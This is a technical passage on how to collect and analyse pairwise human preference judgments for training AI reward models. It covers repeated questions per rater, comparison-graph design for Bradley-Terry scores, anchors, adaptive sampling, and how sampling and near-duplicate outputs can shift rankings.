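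But two answers from each rater do not show whether the fifth with strong preferences love A or hate it. In a second hypothetical population, a fifth of raters value A at 0 and everything else at 1, while the rest value A at 0.1 and everything else at 0. The votes again split 50–50 and agreement is again 62%, but A is now the worst output. A third comparison from each rater would distinguish the two populations, because 24% of raters would choose A all three times in the first and 19% in the second.

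### Indifferent or divided

The simplest argument for asking each rater more than once uses two outputs, A and B. In one population, everyone is indifferent between them and picks at random. In the other, half of the raters strongly prefer A, half strongly prefer B, and everyone follows their preference 95% of the time. Both populations split 50–50, so one comparison per rater can't distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues use this kind of pair to explain why such data can't support any goal that favours broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones.

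If the organiser asks every rater the same question twice and the answers are independent, an indifferent rater will repeat the first answer 50% of the time. A rater with a strong preference, who chooses the same option 95% of the time, will give the same answer twice with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%. Among 20 raters, the organiser would expect about 10 to repeat their answer in the first population and about 18 in the second.

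More generally, when the overall vote splits evenly, the share of raters who give the same answer twice is 1/2 + 2v, where v is the variance across raters of their individual chance of choosing A. A second answer from each rater therefore measures how much raters differ from one another. A result of 70% could mean that half the raters are indifferent and the other half are split between strong preferences, or that everyone has a moderate preference. Distinguishing these cases would require more answers per rater.

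The calculation assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, which may not hold if the rater sees exactly the same pair twice. Gölz and colleagues allow for the possibility that the answers are then perfectly correlated. An indifferent rater who remembers their first choice and repeats it would look like someone with a strong preference, as would a rater who always clicks the answer on the left. An organiser can reduce these problems by leaving a gap between the repeats and swapping the positions of the two outputs, so that a rater who always clicks left contradicts their first answer. The organiser can also use a new pair that tests the same difference, such as a short answer against a long one.

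When raters are forced to choose, a 50–50 split could also come from raters who have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers whether disagreement in binary data comes from lasting differences between people, from ties and non-answers that raters had no way to express, or from both. A "no preference" button lets indifferent raters say so in a single answer. Some probably won't use it, because they would rather guess than admit they have no opinion.

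### What two comparisons can identify

Several mathematical results show that two comparisons per rater can reveal the entire distribution of preferences in a population. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) proved such a result for raters who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, under mild structural conditions. Ge and colleagues proved one for raters who always choose the output they value more, and extended it to noisy choices.

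Both results assume that preferences are linear. A language model can represent each response to a prompt as a list of d numbers, called an embedding, with each number measuring one feature of the response. Each rater has d weights for how much they care about each feature, and their utility for a response is the sum of each feature times its weight. If the features were length and politeness, one rater might put a positive weight on both and another might put a negative weight on length.

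With one comparison per rater, the organiser can recover the average of the raters' weights. Each answer gives a direction in feature space, from the rejected response to the chosen one. If the questions cover all directions evenly, the average of these directions, suitably rescaled, equals the average of the weights. That is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to tell how widely raters vary around the average. If half of them have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every question splits 50–50, whatever the weights are.

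Asking each rater two questions shows how often particular preferences occur together. Ge and colleagues prove that this determines the spread and every finer feature of the distribution. An organiser could then penalise responses that some people love and others hate, or choose several responses so that as many people as possible have one they like. In Halpern and colleagues' example of the first goal, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but an organiser who cares about equality would choose the first response.

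Ge and colleagues can find the best response on average from one comparison per rater, which Gölz and colleagues prove is impossible under different assumptions. First, Ge and colleagues give every rater's list of weights the same overall length, so no rater cares more about responses in general than any other. A majority can still be lukewarm about one prompt, but it must then care more about something else. Second, they assume that the organiser can find a prompt and two responses that differ in any chosen direction, and so can ask about whatever the majority cares about more. The passionate minority in the earlier example breaks the first assumption, and a fixed dataset of ordinary prompts may well break the second.

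The number of raters required also depends on the goal. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of features for both the average and the spread. However, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many raters for average utility and sixteen times as many for a score that also penalises inequality. Finer details of the distribution are far harder to learn from pairs of answers. With ten features, the bound for third-order patterns contains a factor of about 25,000 if each rater answers three questions, and about 285 billion if each answers two. These are upper limits, but they suggest that two answers per rater are mostly useful for measuring spread.

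In this model, one graded answer from each rater can remove the need for a second comparison. If raters say whether their preference exceeds a fixed strength, one answer each can identify the whole distribution for almost any choice of that threshold. Ge and colleagues leave open how many raters this would take. The method also requires "strongly prefer" to mean the same thing to everyone, which is doubtful when some people use strong words more freely than others.

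### One choice among three

Another option is to show raters more outputs at once. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) models raters' utilities as a multivariate normal distribution, so people who like one output may be more or less likely to like another. The paper proves that pairwise votes can't determine these correlations, but that having each rater pick the best of three outputs can.

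The earlier population shows the difference. Every pair split 50–50, but A had half of the first places and B and C had a quarter each. B and C appealed to the same people, so they divided those people's first places between them. If tastes for the three outputs were unrelated and equally varied, each output would get a third of the three-way choices. Each rater still gives only one answer but has to read three outputs.

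The guarantee requires every possible order of any three outputs to occur with at least some minimum probability, γ. The number of observations proven to be enough grows with the square of the number of outputs and with 1/γ²⁴, so it is useless as a practical target when some orders are rare. Growth with the square is unavoidable because every pair of outputs has to appear together often enough to measure the correlation between them.

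Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method by using a person's ranking of four items to predict that person's preference between two others. In simulated data where all items were equally popular but tastes fell into a strong two-way pattern, the model was right 79% of the time when trained on three-way choices and 50%, no better than chance, when trained on pairs.

The advantage over simpler methods mostly disappeared on real data about films, jokes and sushi. On one sushi dataset, the three-way model reached 68% accuracy, against about 66% for a logit model, the family to which Bradley-Terry belongs. On the jokes, both reached 61%. Some items were much more popular than others, so knowing a person's other tastes did little to improve predictions. The correlations mattered more when choosing a set of items. The logit model recommended fatty tuna and ordinary tuna as the best two-item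 menu, although they appeal to much the same people. The three-way model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which some people who care less for tuna love. With that change, more people in the test data found their favourite on the menu.

### How much a personal model needs

A personalized reward model predicts what one user will like. Training a separate model from scratch for each user would take far more judgments than any one user is likely to give, so developers look for patterns that many people share. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes the usual approach. The developer first trains a small number of shared scoring functions on a large dataset with rater identifiers, then represents each person's preferences as a weighted combination of those functions. To add a new person, the developer keeps the scoring functions fixed and estimates only that person's weights.

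Freedman reports that Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) inferred a user's weights from as few as ten comparisons. Freedman also reports that Barreto and colleagues (2026) derived guarantees for how the error depends on the number of raters and training examples.

Adding one more person takes ten comparisons, but this relies on the shared functions already learned from earlier raters. If none of those raters had a certain taste, no combination of the functions may represent it, and ten answers from a new user with that taste won't reveal the missing function. The ten questions must also be informative. If someone compares ten pairs that differ only in length, the developer learns little about that person's other preferences.

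By this standard, Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per rater is more than enough. Voters in the August 2024 Chatbot Arena log averaged fewer than four votes each, which is too few.

### Using known groups instead

Knowing something about raters can partly replace asking them more questions. Suppose half of users value only response A and the other half value only response B. Average utility can't exceed 0.5 if everyone must receive the same response, or the same random mix, but it can reach 1 if the developer knows which half each user belongs to. One comparison per rater is then enough to learn each half's favourite.

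Brodkey and colleagues developed an algorithm that does this for many overlapping groups at once. With one comparison per rater, it gives every group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response, and the developer is free to serve it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. The number of raters needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of the population takes about twenty times as many raters in total as reaching it for the whole population.

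The researchers tested the algorithm by simulating one comparison from each person's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 on average, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Even the higher figure is low, which suggests that distortion in real populations can be much lower than in the worst case, though four coffees are an easy test. The approach also depends on choosing groups that predict taste. If the known groups are unrelated to what people like, the original bound still applies.

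### The cost in distinct people

When people disagree, taking more answers from each rater increases the error of an estimate based on the same total number of answers. The table shows the typical error in estimating the share who prefer A to B, with about 1,000 answers, for the two populations from the earlier example. In the last row, each person counts equally, whether they answered once or twice.

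| Plan | Indifferent raters | Divided raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raters answer once | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 500 raters answer twice | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 raters answer ten times | 1.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 800 raters answer once, 100 answer twice | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |

In the divided population, 1,000 answers from 100 people give only about as much information as 121 answers from different people, because asking someone the same thing again mostly confirms their earlier answer. In the indifferent population, repeated questions lose no information because every answer is an independent coin toss. Less information is also lost if each rater's questions concern different outputs and the rater's preferences about those outputs are only loosely related.

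The plan in the last row is the most attractive because it estimates the average almost as well as asking 1,000 separate people, and its 100 repeated answers are easily enough to distinguish 50% agreement from 90%. An organiser who wants personal models or a representative set would need more people to give more judgments each, but one who only wants to know whether a close vote reflects indifference or conflict can find out with a tenth of the judgments or slightly more.

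### Inconsistent and mistaken answers

All these methods treat a rater's answers as evidence of stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that this assumption is often wrong. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored two descriptions of the same kind of nuclear sabotage at 100 and 0.

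This inconsistency makes the repeated-question test harder to interpret. Low agreement might mean that raters have no preference, or that they have a strong one and answered carelessly. The model of Gölz and colleagues can't distinguish these two cases because it gives everyone the same β. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute most of the 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM to content that gives people nothing to have an opinion about, such as a greeting. Raters might therefore answer more consistently when the repeated questions are about more substantial responses.

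In PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, but the higher scores are not necessarily the correct ones. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link may be partly an artifact of the scale, and filtering could remove people who really do hold a more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

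They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so an organiser can't screen for it in advance and has to repeat some questions. Repeating some early in a session and others late would also show whether answers become less reliable as raters tire, and therefore how many questions are worth asking in one sitting.

Repeated questions will not catch a rater who makes the same mistake every time. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer with perfect consistency, and 90% agreement on repeats would then reflect two readings of the instructions. These errors do more damage when each rater supplies many answers, because one misunderstanding affects all of them. Asking a few raters to explain their choices is probably the easiest way to detect such misunderstandings.

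### Keeping answers linked

The benefits of collecting many judgments from each rater are lost if the organiser stores each comparison as a separate anonymous record. The dataset needs a code that links each rater's answers, but the code doesn't have to identify the rater. A code that expires at the end of the session is enough to compare answers to a question repeated within that session. Personal models need a code that lasts as long as the rater keeps contributing, which carries a greater privacy risk because a long history of prompts and opinions can reveal someone's identity even without a name.

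## Which pairs of outputs to compare

An organiser who knows how many judgments to collect still has to choose the pairs. Ten outputs make 45 possible pairs, so a budget of 90 comparisons could cover every pair twice or put ten votes on each of nine pairs. With the same budget, one plan can leave its least certain score difference three times as uncertain as another plan does. We assume for now that the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that one score per output correctly predicts the votes on every pair. The choice of pairs then affects only how precise the scores are. When the model fails, it also affects which scores the estimates converge to as votes are added.

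### When finite scores exist

In the comparison graph, each point is an output and each link joins two outputs that raters compared, weighted by the number of comparisons. If the graph splits into two unconnected parts, more votes on the same pairs cannot show how the outputs in one part compare with those in the other. Adding 5 to every score in one part, for example, would not change the prediction for any pair that raters compared.

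Even a connected graph may not yield usable scores. If A wins every comparison it takes part in, raising A's score always improves the fit, so the best-fitting score is infinite. L. R. Ford Jr. showed in 1957 that the best-fitting scores are finite exactly when a chain of wins leads from every output to every other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) restate his condition in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the condition holds and all three scores are equal. If A beat C instead, it fails, because no chain of wins leads back to A. A knockout tournament with one vote per match always fails this condition, because the champion never loses.

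*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard remedies. The analyst can add a penalty for extreme scores, or start from a prior belief about how far apart the scores are likely to be. Either produces finite scores from any set of votes, but where Ford's condition fails, the size of the gap depends on the strength of the penalty or prior. The usual penalty on squared scores makes the average score in each unconnected part of the graph zero, so the analyst assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the parts are equally good on average.

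### Why indirect comparisons are less certain

Suppose raters compare A with B m times, and A's true chance of winning is p. With enough votes, the estimated score difference has a variance of about

1 / (m × p × (1 − p)).

For two equally good outputs, p is 0.5 and the variance is 4/m. Ten comparisons give a variance of 0.4 and a standard error (its square root) of 0.63. Lopsided pairs are less informative. If A wins 90% of the time, each vote gives only 36% as much information as a vote between equally good outputs.

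If raters have compared A with C and C with B, but never A with B, the analyst estimates the difference between A and B by adding the two estimated differences. Their errors are independent, so their variances also add. When two separate chains of comparisons connect A and B, the analyst can average the two estimates, weighting each by its precision (1 divided by its variance). The precision of the average is then the sum of the two precisions.

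Electrical resistors follow the same two rules: resistances add up along a single path, and parallel paths lower the total. An analyst can therefore treat each compared pair as a resistor with resistance 1/(m × p × (1 − p)). The variance of the score difference between two outputs is then the effective resistance between them, which accounts for every route through the network. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove this in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* for large numbers of outputs, if the network is well enough connected.

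A computer can find the effective resistances for any plan from a matrix L with a row and a column for each output. The entry for a pair is minus its weight m × p × (1 − p), and each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights of all pairs that include that output. The effective resistance between A and B is L⁺(A,A) + L⁺(B,B) − 2L⁺(A,B), where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L (the closest available substitute for an inverse).

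### Five ways to spend 90 comparisons

The table shows these rules applied to ten equally good outputs. For each plan, it gives the standard errors for the least certain pairs in log-odds, the scale of Bradley-Terry scores.

| Plan | Least certain pairs | Variance | Standard error | Chance that no finite scores exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs, 2 votes each | all equally certain | 0.40 | 0.63 | under 0.01% |
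| 15 well-spread pairs, 6 votes each | pairs with no direct votes | 0.53 | 0.73 | under 0.01% |
| Star: one output against each of the others, 10 votes each | two outer outputs | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.7% |
| Chain: each output against the next, 10 votes each | the two ends | 3.60 | 1.90 | 1.7% |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair with 2 votes | outputs in different groups, neither in the joining pair | 2.73 | 1.65 | 50% |

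If every pair is compared twice, the two direct votes between A and B have a variance of 4/2 = 2, or a precision of 0.5. The eight indirect routes, one through each of the other outputs, each have a variance of 2 + 2 = 4, or a precision of 0.25. The total precision is 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.5, four-fifths of it from votes on other pairs, so the variance is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

In the star, each spoke has ten votes and a variance of 0.4. Two outer outputs are two spokes apart, so the variance of their difference is 0.8. The ends of the chain are nine links apart, so the variance of their difference is 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, although neighbours in the chain are measured as precisely as any pair in the first plan.

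In the plan with two groups, 88 votes are left for the 20 pairs inside the groups, an average of 4.4 per pair. Between two members of the same group, the direct votes have a precision of 4.4/4 = 1.1 and the three indirect routes have 0.55 each, so the total precision is 2.75 and the variance is 0.36. The joining pair has two votes, so its variance is 4/2 = 2. A comparison between outputs in different groups, neither of them in the joining pair, runs through the first group, across the joining pair and through the second group. Its variance is 0.36 + 2 + 0.36, or about 2.73, and almost three-quarters of that comes from the joining pair.

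An error of one standard error would make two equal outputs look like a 65–35 contest under the first plan and an 87–13 contest if they were at opposite ends of the chain. For the two groups, even a standard error of 1.65 is too optimistic, because the formula assumes many votes on every important link and only two votes join the groups. Half the time, those two votes agree, so one group has never beaten the other and no finite scores exist.

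The organiser can largely fix this plan without collecting more votes. Moving 16 votes from inside the groups to the joining pair, which then has 18, cuts the standard error across the groups from 1.65 to 1.05 and the chance of having no finite scores to about 0.1%. Standard errors within the groups rise only from 0.60 to 0.67. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, recommend the same remedy for large graphs. For two dense groups joined by one pair, they suggest comparing each pair inside a group once and the joining pair as many times as there are outputs. Bottlenecks like this arise easily when an organiser collects data in batches and compares outputs mostly with others in the same batch.

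A good design needs few pairs, as the second plan in the table shows. That plan compares each output with only three others, and any two outputs it doesn't compare directly have exactly one opponent in common. Thirty of the 45 pairs have no direct votes, yet their standard error is only 0.73.

### What changes as outputs multiply

The shape of the graph matters more as the number of outputs grows. Suppose the organiser has 100 outputs instead of ten, and ten times the budget, so the number of votes per output is the same. If the pairs are well spread, the typical standard error stays at about 0.7. The standard error between two outer outputs of a star rises slightly, from 0.89 to 0.94. The standard error between the ends of a chain rises from 1.90 to 6.6, which makes the comparison useless.

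In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues calculate the smallest worst-case error that any method could achieve on a given graph. On the best graphs, the average squared error per output is proportional to the number of outputs divided by the number of comparisons, so twice as many outputs need about twice as many comparisons to keep the same error. Comparing all pairs achieves this rate, and so does a star. On a chain, a ring, or two dense groups joined by one pair with votes spread evenly over the links, the error grows at least as fast as the square of the number of outputs, so twice as many outputs need at least four times as many comparisons.

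An expander can also achieve the best rate. This is a graph in which each output has only a few opponents, but no large group of outputs is poorly linked to the rest. Shah and colleagues recommend this design for small budgets. With 100 outputs, comparing every pair takes at least 4,950 votes, while comparing each output with three opponents takes at least 150.

They also tested five graph shapes in three experiments, each with 140 crowdworkers. The workers compared the areas of circles in one experiment, the ages of people in photographs in another and the distances between cities in the third. The researchers fitted a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model to the answers of five workers at a time. Comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest, as the theory predicts. However, these questions have correct answers, and the researchers warn that real data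 may not match the predictions when the model is wrong.

Han and colleagues give a bound for each pair of outputs on almost any graph. The bound uses effective resistance and the spectral gap, which measures how well connected the whole graph is. The definition of the spectral gap assigns each output a number, so that the numbers average zero and their squares add up to one. Each compared pair then contributes the squared difference between its two numbers, multiplied by the pair's weight. The spectral gap is the smallest total that any choice of numbers can produce. It is small when two large groups of outputs have few links between them, because giving one group positive numbers and the other negative ones produces a small total.

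For the plans in the table, the spectral gap is 5 with all pairs, 3 with the 15 well-spread pairs, 2.5 for the star, 0.24 for the chain and 0.17 for the two groups. The two groups do worse than the chain on this measure, although the chain's least certain pair is less certain than theirs. The measures disagree because effective resistance describes one pair, while the spectral gap reflects the weakest division of the whole graph.

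With n outputs whose scores stay within a fixed range, the bound says that the error in a score difference is at most a constant times

√(R × log n) + (log n)² / g,

where R is the pair's effective resistance, g is the spectral gap and log is the natural logarithm. The first term is the pair's own sampling error, with an allowance for the large number of pairs that could go wrong. The second covers errors that build up across the graph because scores are not a simple average of votes. For the bound to hold, the spectral gap must grow faster than (log n)².

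The second term can matter even when a pair has very low effective resistance. Han and colleagues consider two hubs that are never compared with each other but are each compared L times with every other output. If one hub truly beats the other 80% of the time and the other outputs' scores lie midway between theirs, the estimated gap between the hubs is too large by about 3/(4L). Its standard error is about 3/√((n − 2)L). With 20 votes per pair and 1,000 other outputs, the bias is 0.038 and the standard error only 0.021. Adding more outputs reduces the standard error but not the bias, because each new output adds another score estimated from only 40 votes.

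For pairs chosen at random, Han and colleagues turn the bound into a condition on the least likely pair. Pairs may have different chances of selection, but n times the smallest chance must grow faster than (log n)². If it does, the errors in all the scores shrink together as n increases, however unequal the other chances are.

This minimum is log n times the level at which a random graph becomes connected. If every pair has the same chance q of being compared, a given output gets no comparisons with probability of about e^(−nq), so the expected number of isolated outputs is about n × e^(−nq). That number falls below one when q exceeds (log n)/n. With 1,000 outputs, the connectivity threshold is about seven opponents per output, while the minimum of (log n)² is about 48.

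These results can't be used directly to choose a sample size, because they describe how the error changes as the number of outputs grows and either leave out constants or use very cautious ones. For example, Bong and Rinaldo prove that if the spectral gap is at least 2 log n, the chance that Ford's condition fails is at most 2/√n. The plan that compares all pairs of ten outputs twice just meets this requirement. The bound on its failure rate is 63%, but the actual rate is about one in 13,000. For a particular study, an organiser would do better to calculate the effective resistances for the intended graph, then simulate votes from plausible scores and count how often the fit fails.

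### Random pairs

The simplest design is to pick each pair at random. If an organiser drew 90 comparisons at random from the 45 pairs, about six pairs would get no votes, and the typical standard error would rise from 0.63 to a little under 0.7. This small loss of precision is worth accepting because raters do not need to coordinate and early votes do not affect which pairs are compared later.

In a well-connected graph, the precision of a comparison depends mostly on how many votes each of the two outputs has, whoever the opponents were. Han and colleagues prove a version of this for graphs that compare each pair at most once. For evenly matched outputs, the standard error is roughly

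2 × √(1/N(A) + 1/N(B)),

where N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of votes involving A and B. With 18 votes each, this gives 0.67, close to the exact 0.63. With 200 each, it gives 0.2, which is the score difference between outputs that split their votes 55–45. A new output with ten votes has a standard error of about 0.64 against an established one with a thousand, and more votes for the established output would barely reduce it.

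Because the number of comparisons per output matters so much, it helps to equalise it. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a method for ranking a language model's candidate answers, compares each candidate with exactly four random others. It fits Bradley-Terry scores instead of counting wins, since a candidate that happened to face four weak opponents would otherwise look too good. It also adds a small penalty to keep the scores finite, because about one in eight equally good candidates would win or lose all four comparisons by chance.

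Random pairs work well when many raters each make a few independent judgments, or when the organiser doesn't know which outputs are similar in quality. With a small number of outputs, a fixed list of pairs works slightly better and is just as easy to use.

### Balanced blocks

If raters can rank several outputs at once, the organiser can use a balanced incomplete block design. Each rater ranks a block of outputs, every output appears in the same number of blocks, and every pair appears together equally often. With ten outputs, 15 blocks of four can include each pair twice. Each ranking of four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, so the 15 blocks give 90, the same coverage as the first plan in the table.

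However, these comparisons carry less information than 90 separate votes, because a rater who ranks A above B and B above C has implied that A beats C. Fang and colleagues note that analysts often treat such pairs as independent, which here would give a standard error of 0.63 when the true figure is about 0.82. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this mistake by extending Bradley-Terry to rankings. It assumes that a rater picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. Under this model, the 15 rankings give a standard error of 0.79, which makes each ranking worth almost four independent comparisons.

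Ranking responses in blocks takes less reading than comparing them in separate pairs. After reading 60 responses, raters can produce 15 rankings of four or 30 pairwise comparisons, but the comparisons provide only about half as much information. The advantage of blocks is greatest when responses are long, provided that raters can still judge them carefully. Shah and colleagues expect choices to become noisier as raters see more options, and cite advice from psychology that raters should see no more than seven. For blocks of a small fixed size, they find that spreading the judgments evenly over all possible blocks gives the best rate.

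Exact balance can require many blocks when the list of outputs is long. For 129 outputs, the smallest perfectly balanced plan with blocks of four needs 4,128 blocks. An organiser with too few raters for that can use random blocks and have each output appear roughly the same number of times.

The order of outputs within a block may also need balancing. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, study AI models that score outputs in sequence, where one score can affect the next. They find that a Williams square, which balances each item's position and which item comes just before it, can improve efficiency when the items are close in quality. It may not help as much with human raters, but it is easy to try.

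### A common anchor

Some organisers compare every output with a single anchor, which produces a star. A star is easy to extend, because a new output only has to be compared with the anchor. With equally good outputs and the same budget, the standard error of the difference between the anchor and any other output is 0.63, the same as when raters compare all pairs. But the star estimates that difference entirely from direct votes, so the estimate does not depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. This is useful when the organiser mainly wants to know whether each output beats an existing product.

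The choice of anchor is critical for ranking the other outputs. If the anchor beats each of the nine others 90% of the time, the standard error of the difference between two of their scores is 1.49, compared with 0.89 when the anchor is evenly matched with them. There is also a 98% chance that at least one of the nine loses all ten of its comparisons, in which case finite scores can't be estimated for all the outputs.

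*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as anchors on 750 prompts. The judges were AI models, which made it affordable to compare every pair of models on every prompt and use the resulting ranking as a reference. Mid-ranked anchors reproduced this ranking best, while the strongest and weakest did worst. With one of the judges, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.96 for the best anchor and 0.82 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set.

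The reason is that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts revealed little about how the other models differed. On average, two models received different verdicts against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% for the most informative anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 55–45 advantage between two models takes about 1,010 prompts with the most informative anchor and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark has. These figures are for AI judges, but human votes would also be wasted on contests whose result is nearly certain.

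Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside anchor for three or fewer models, since comparing all pairs takes no more judgments. With more models, they suggest choosing a mid-ranked one as the anchor and checking it on a small sample first. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors. An organiser could also use two or three anchors and compare them with each other, so that the results would depend less on a single output.

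### Adaptive sampling

An adaptive plan can avoid pairs with a clear winner and focus on outputs that are still hard to separate. Suppose an organiser only wants to find the best of the ten outputs. After comparing each pair once, they could use the remaining 45 votes to compare the top three, with another 15 votes per pair. If those three are evenly matched, the standard error of the difference between any two is about 0.4, compared with 0.63 when all pairs get two votes.

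The first round could eliminate the wrong outputs. Each output has had only nine votes by then, and the standard error of the estimated difference between two equally good outputs is still 0.89, so a good output could easily miss the top three by chance. It would then get no more votes that might correct the mistake.

Adaptive sampling also complicates the analysis. Standard error formulas usually assume that earlier results did not influence the choice of pairs, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. If Bradley-Terry is only an approximation, sampling a pair more often also shifts the scores toward that pair's results. To correct for this, the analyst divides each vote's weight by the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment, so the platform has to record these probabilities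 as it collects the votes.

The correction works badly when some pairs have a tiny probability of selection, because a single vote on one of them can dominate the result. Reserving some comparisons for random pairs limits the damage. With 45 pairs and a tenth of the comparisons drawn at random, every pair has at least a 1 in 450 chance of selection, so no vote counts for more than ten times what it would under purely random sampling.

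Sargent and colleagues show that using an AI judge to predict human votes can reduce how much random sampling is needed. In their simulations, this cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without loss of precision. But unless the judge predicts human votes perfectly, the platform must keep randomly sampling some of them for as long as it wants reliable estimates for every pair.

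## How the choice of pairs changes the scores

The precision calculations in the previous section assumed that one score per output correctly predicts every vote. That assumption often fails when raters disagree. Two organisers can then poll the same public about the same outputs and get different rankings because they compared different pairs, however many votes they collect.

### What Bradley-Terry training matches

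Suppose an organiser picks the two outputs in each comparison independently, and picks output x with probability D(x). Suppose also that training is unrestricted, meaning that each output can take any score. (A neural network has less freedom, because its scores for different responses depend on the same parameters.) With unlimited votes, training finds the scores s that minimise

−Σ D(x) × D(z) × P(x beats z) × log σ(s(x) − s(z)),

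where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of outputs, P(x beats z) is the share of raters who prefer x to z, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For output x, this gives

Σ D(z) × P(x beats z) = Σ D(z) × σ(s(x) − s(z)),

where both sums run over the opponents z. The left side is x's Borda score against opponents drawn from D. The right side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for x against the same opponents. It increases with s(x), and it is the same function of s(x) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score. An output will sometimes draw itself as an opponent. Counting that as a tie adds the same amount to both sides and ensures that all outputs face the same opponents.

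Training therefore has to match each output's overall win rate, but it can be wrong about individual pairs. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation goes back to Zermelo, and most early statements of it assumed the Bradley-Terry model was correct. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, so the result also holds when raters disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the ranking still follows win rates if the analyst adds the usual penalty on squared scores and gives every pair equal weight.

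The problem arises only when one score has to fit several pairs. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that on a single pair, the same training always favours the majority's choice. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which predicts exactly 60%.

### A winner that depends on the opponents

Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them in the order B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. The table gives the Borda scores for different shares of C among the opponents, with the rest split evenly between A and B.

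| Share of opponents that are C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | A |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | tie |
| 33% | 0.567 | 0.633 | B |
| 60% | 0.580 | 0.780 | B |

When the opponent is A or B, A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's (50% against 40%, or 60% against 50%). When the opponent is C, B's win rate is 40 points higher than A's (100% against 60%). If c is the share of opponents that are C, A's lead over B is 0.1 × (1 − c) − 0.4 × c, which is zero when c is 20%. A ranks first when c is below 20% and B ranks first when it is above, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

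More votes do not help. Even with unlimited votes and equal shares of the three outputs, the fitted scores predict that A beats B 42% of the time, although A won 60% of the direct votes between them in the same dataset.

An organiser could reasonably want either A or B to win. A wins every head-to-head contest, but 40% of raters put it last, while nobody puts B last. The pair distribution determines which one wins, so an organiser who never thought about it has chosen between them by accident.

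When sampling is uneven, the ranking of two rarely sampled outputs against each other is especially unreliable. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which this causes a serious error. In a version with β = 5 (so a rater almost always picks an output worth 1 over one worth 0), 97% of raters value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. A has over six times B's average utility and would win 71% of direct votes between them. But if 99% of opponents are C, the ranking depends almost entirely on how A and B do against C. A wins 3.2% of those votes and B wins 3.6%, because the 3% who value B almost always pick it over C, so B ranks above A.

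This does no harm if the developer can use C, the best of the three. But the language model might almost never write C, and developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Training would then mostly shift probability from A to B. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves.

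### Near-duplicates as uneven coverage

Pairs can also become unbalanced even when the organiser samples every output equally. Suppose a language model writes the candidates in the earlier example and produces three wordings of A, three of B and one of C. C makes up 14% of the opponents, and A ranks first. If the model writes a second wording of C, C's share rises to 25% and B ranks first. The second wording adds no information about what people want, but it has the same effect as sampling C more often.

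Near-duplicates are common in preference data because a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers. Merging exact copies is easy, but paraphrases are harder to identify. In an arena, a company could also enter several similar models on purpose.

Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an output within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the two outputs scores within δ of each other. They prove that standard training does not meet this condition, even when the data contain the true win rate for every pair.

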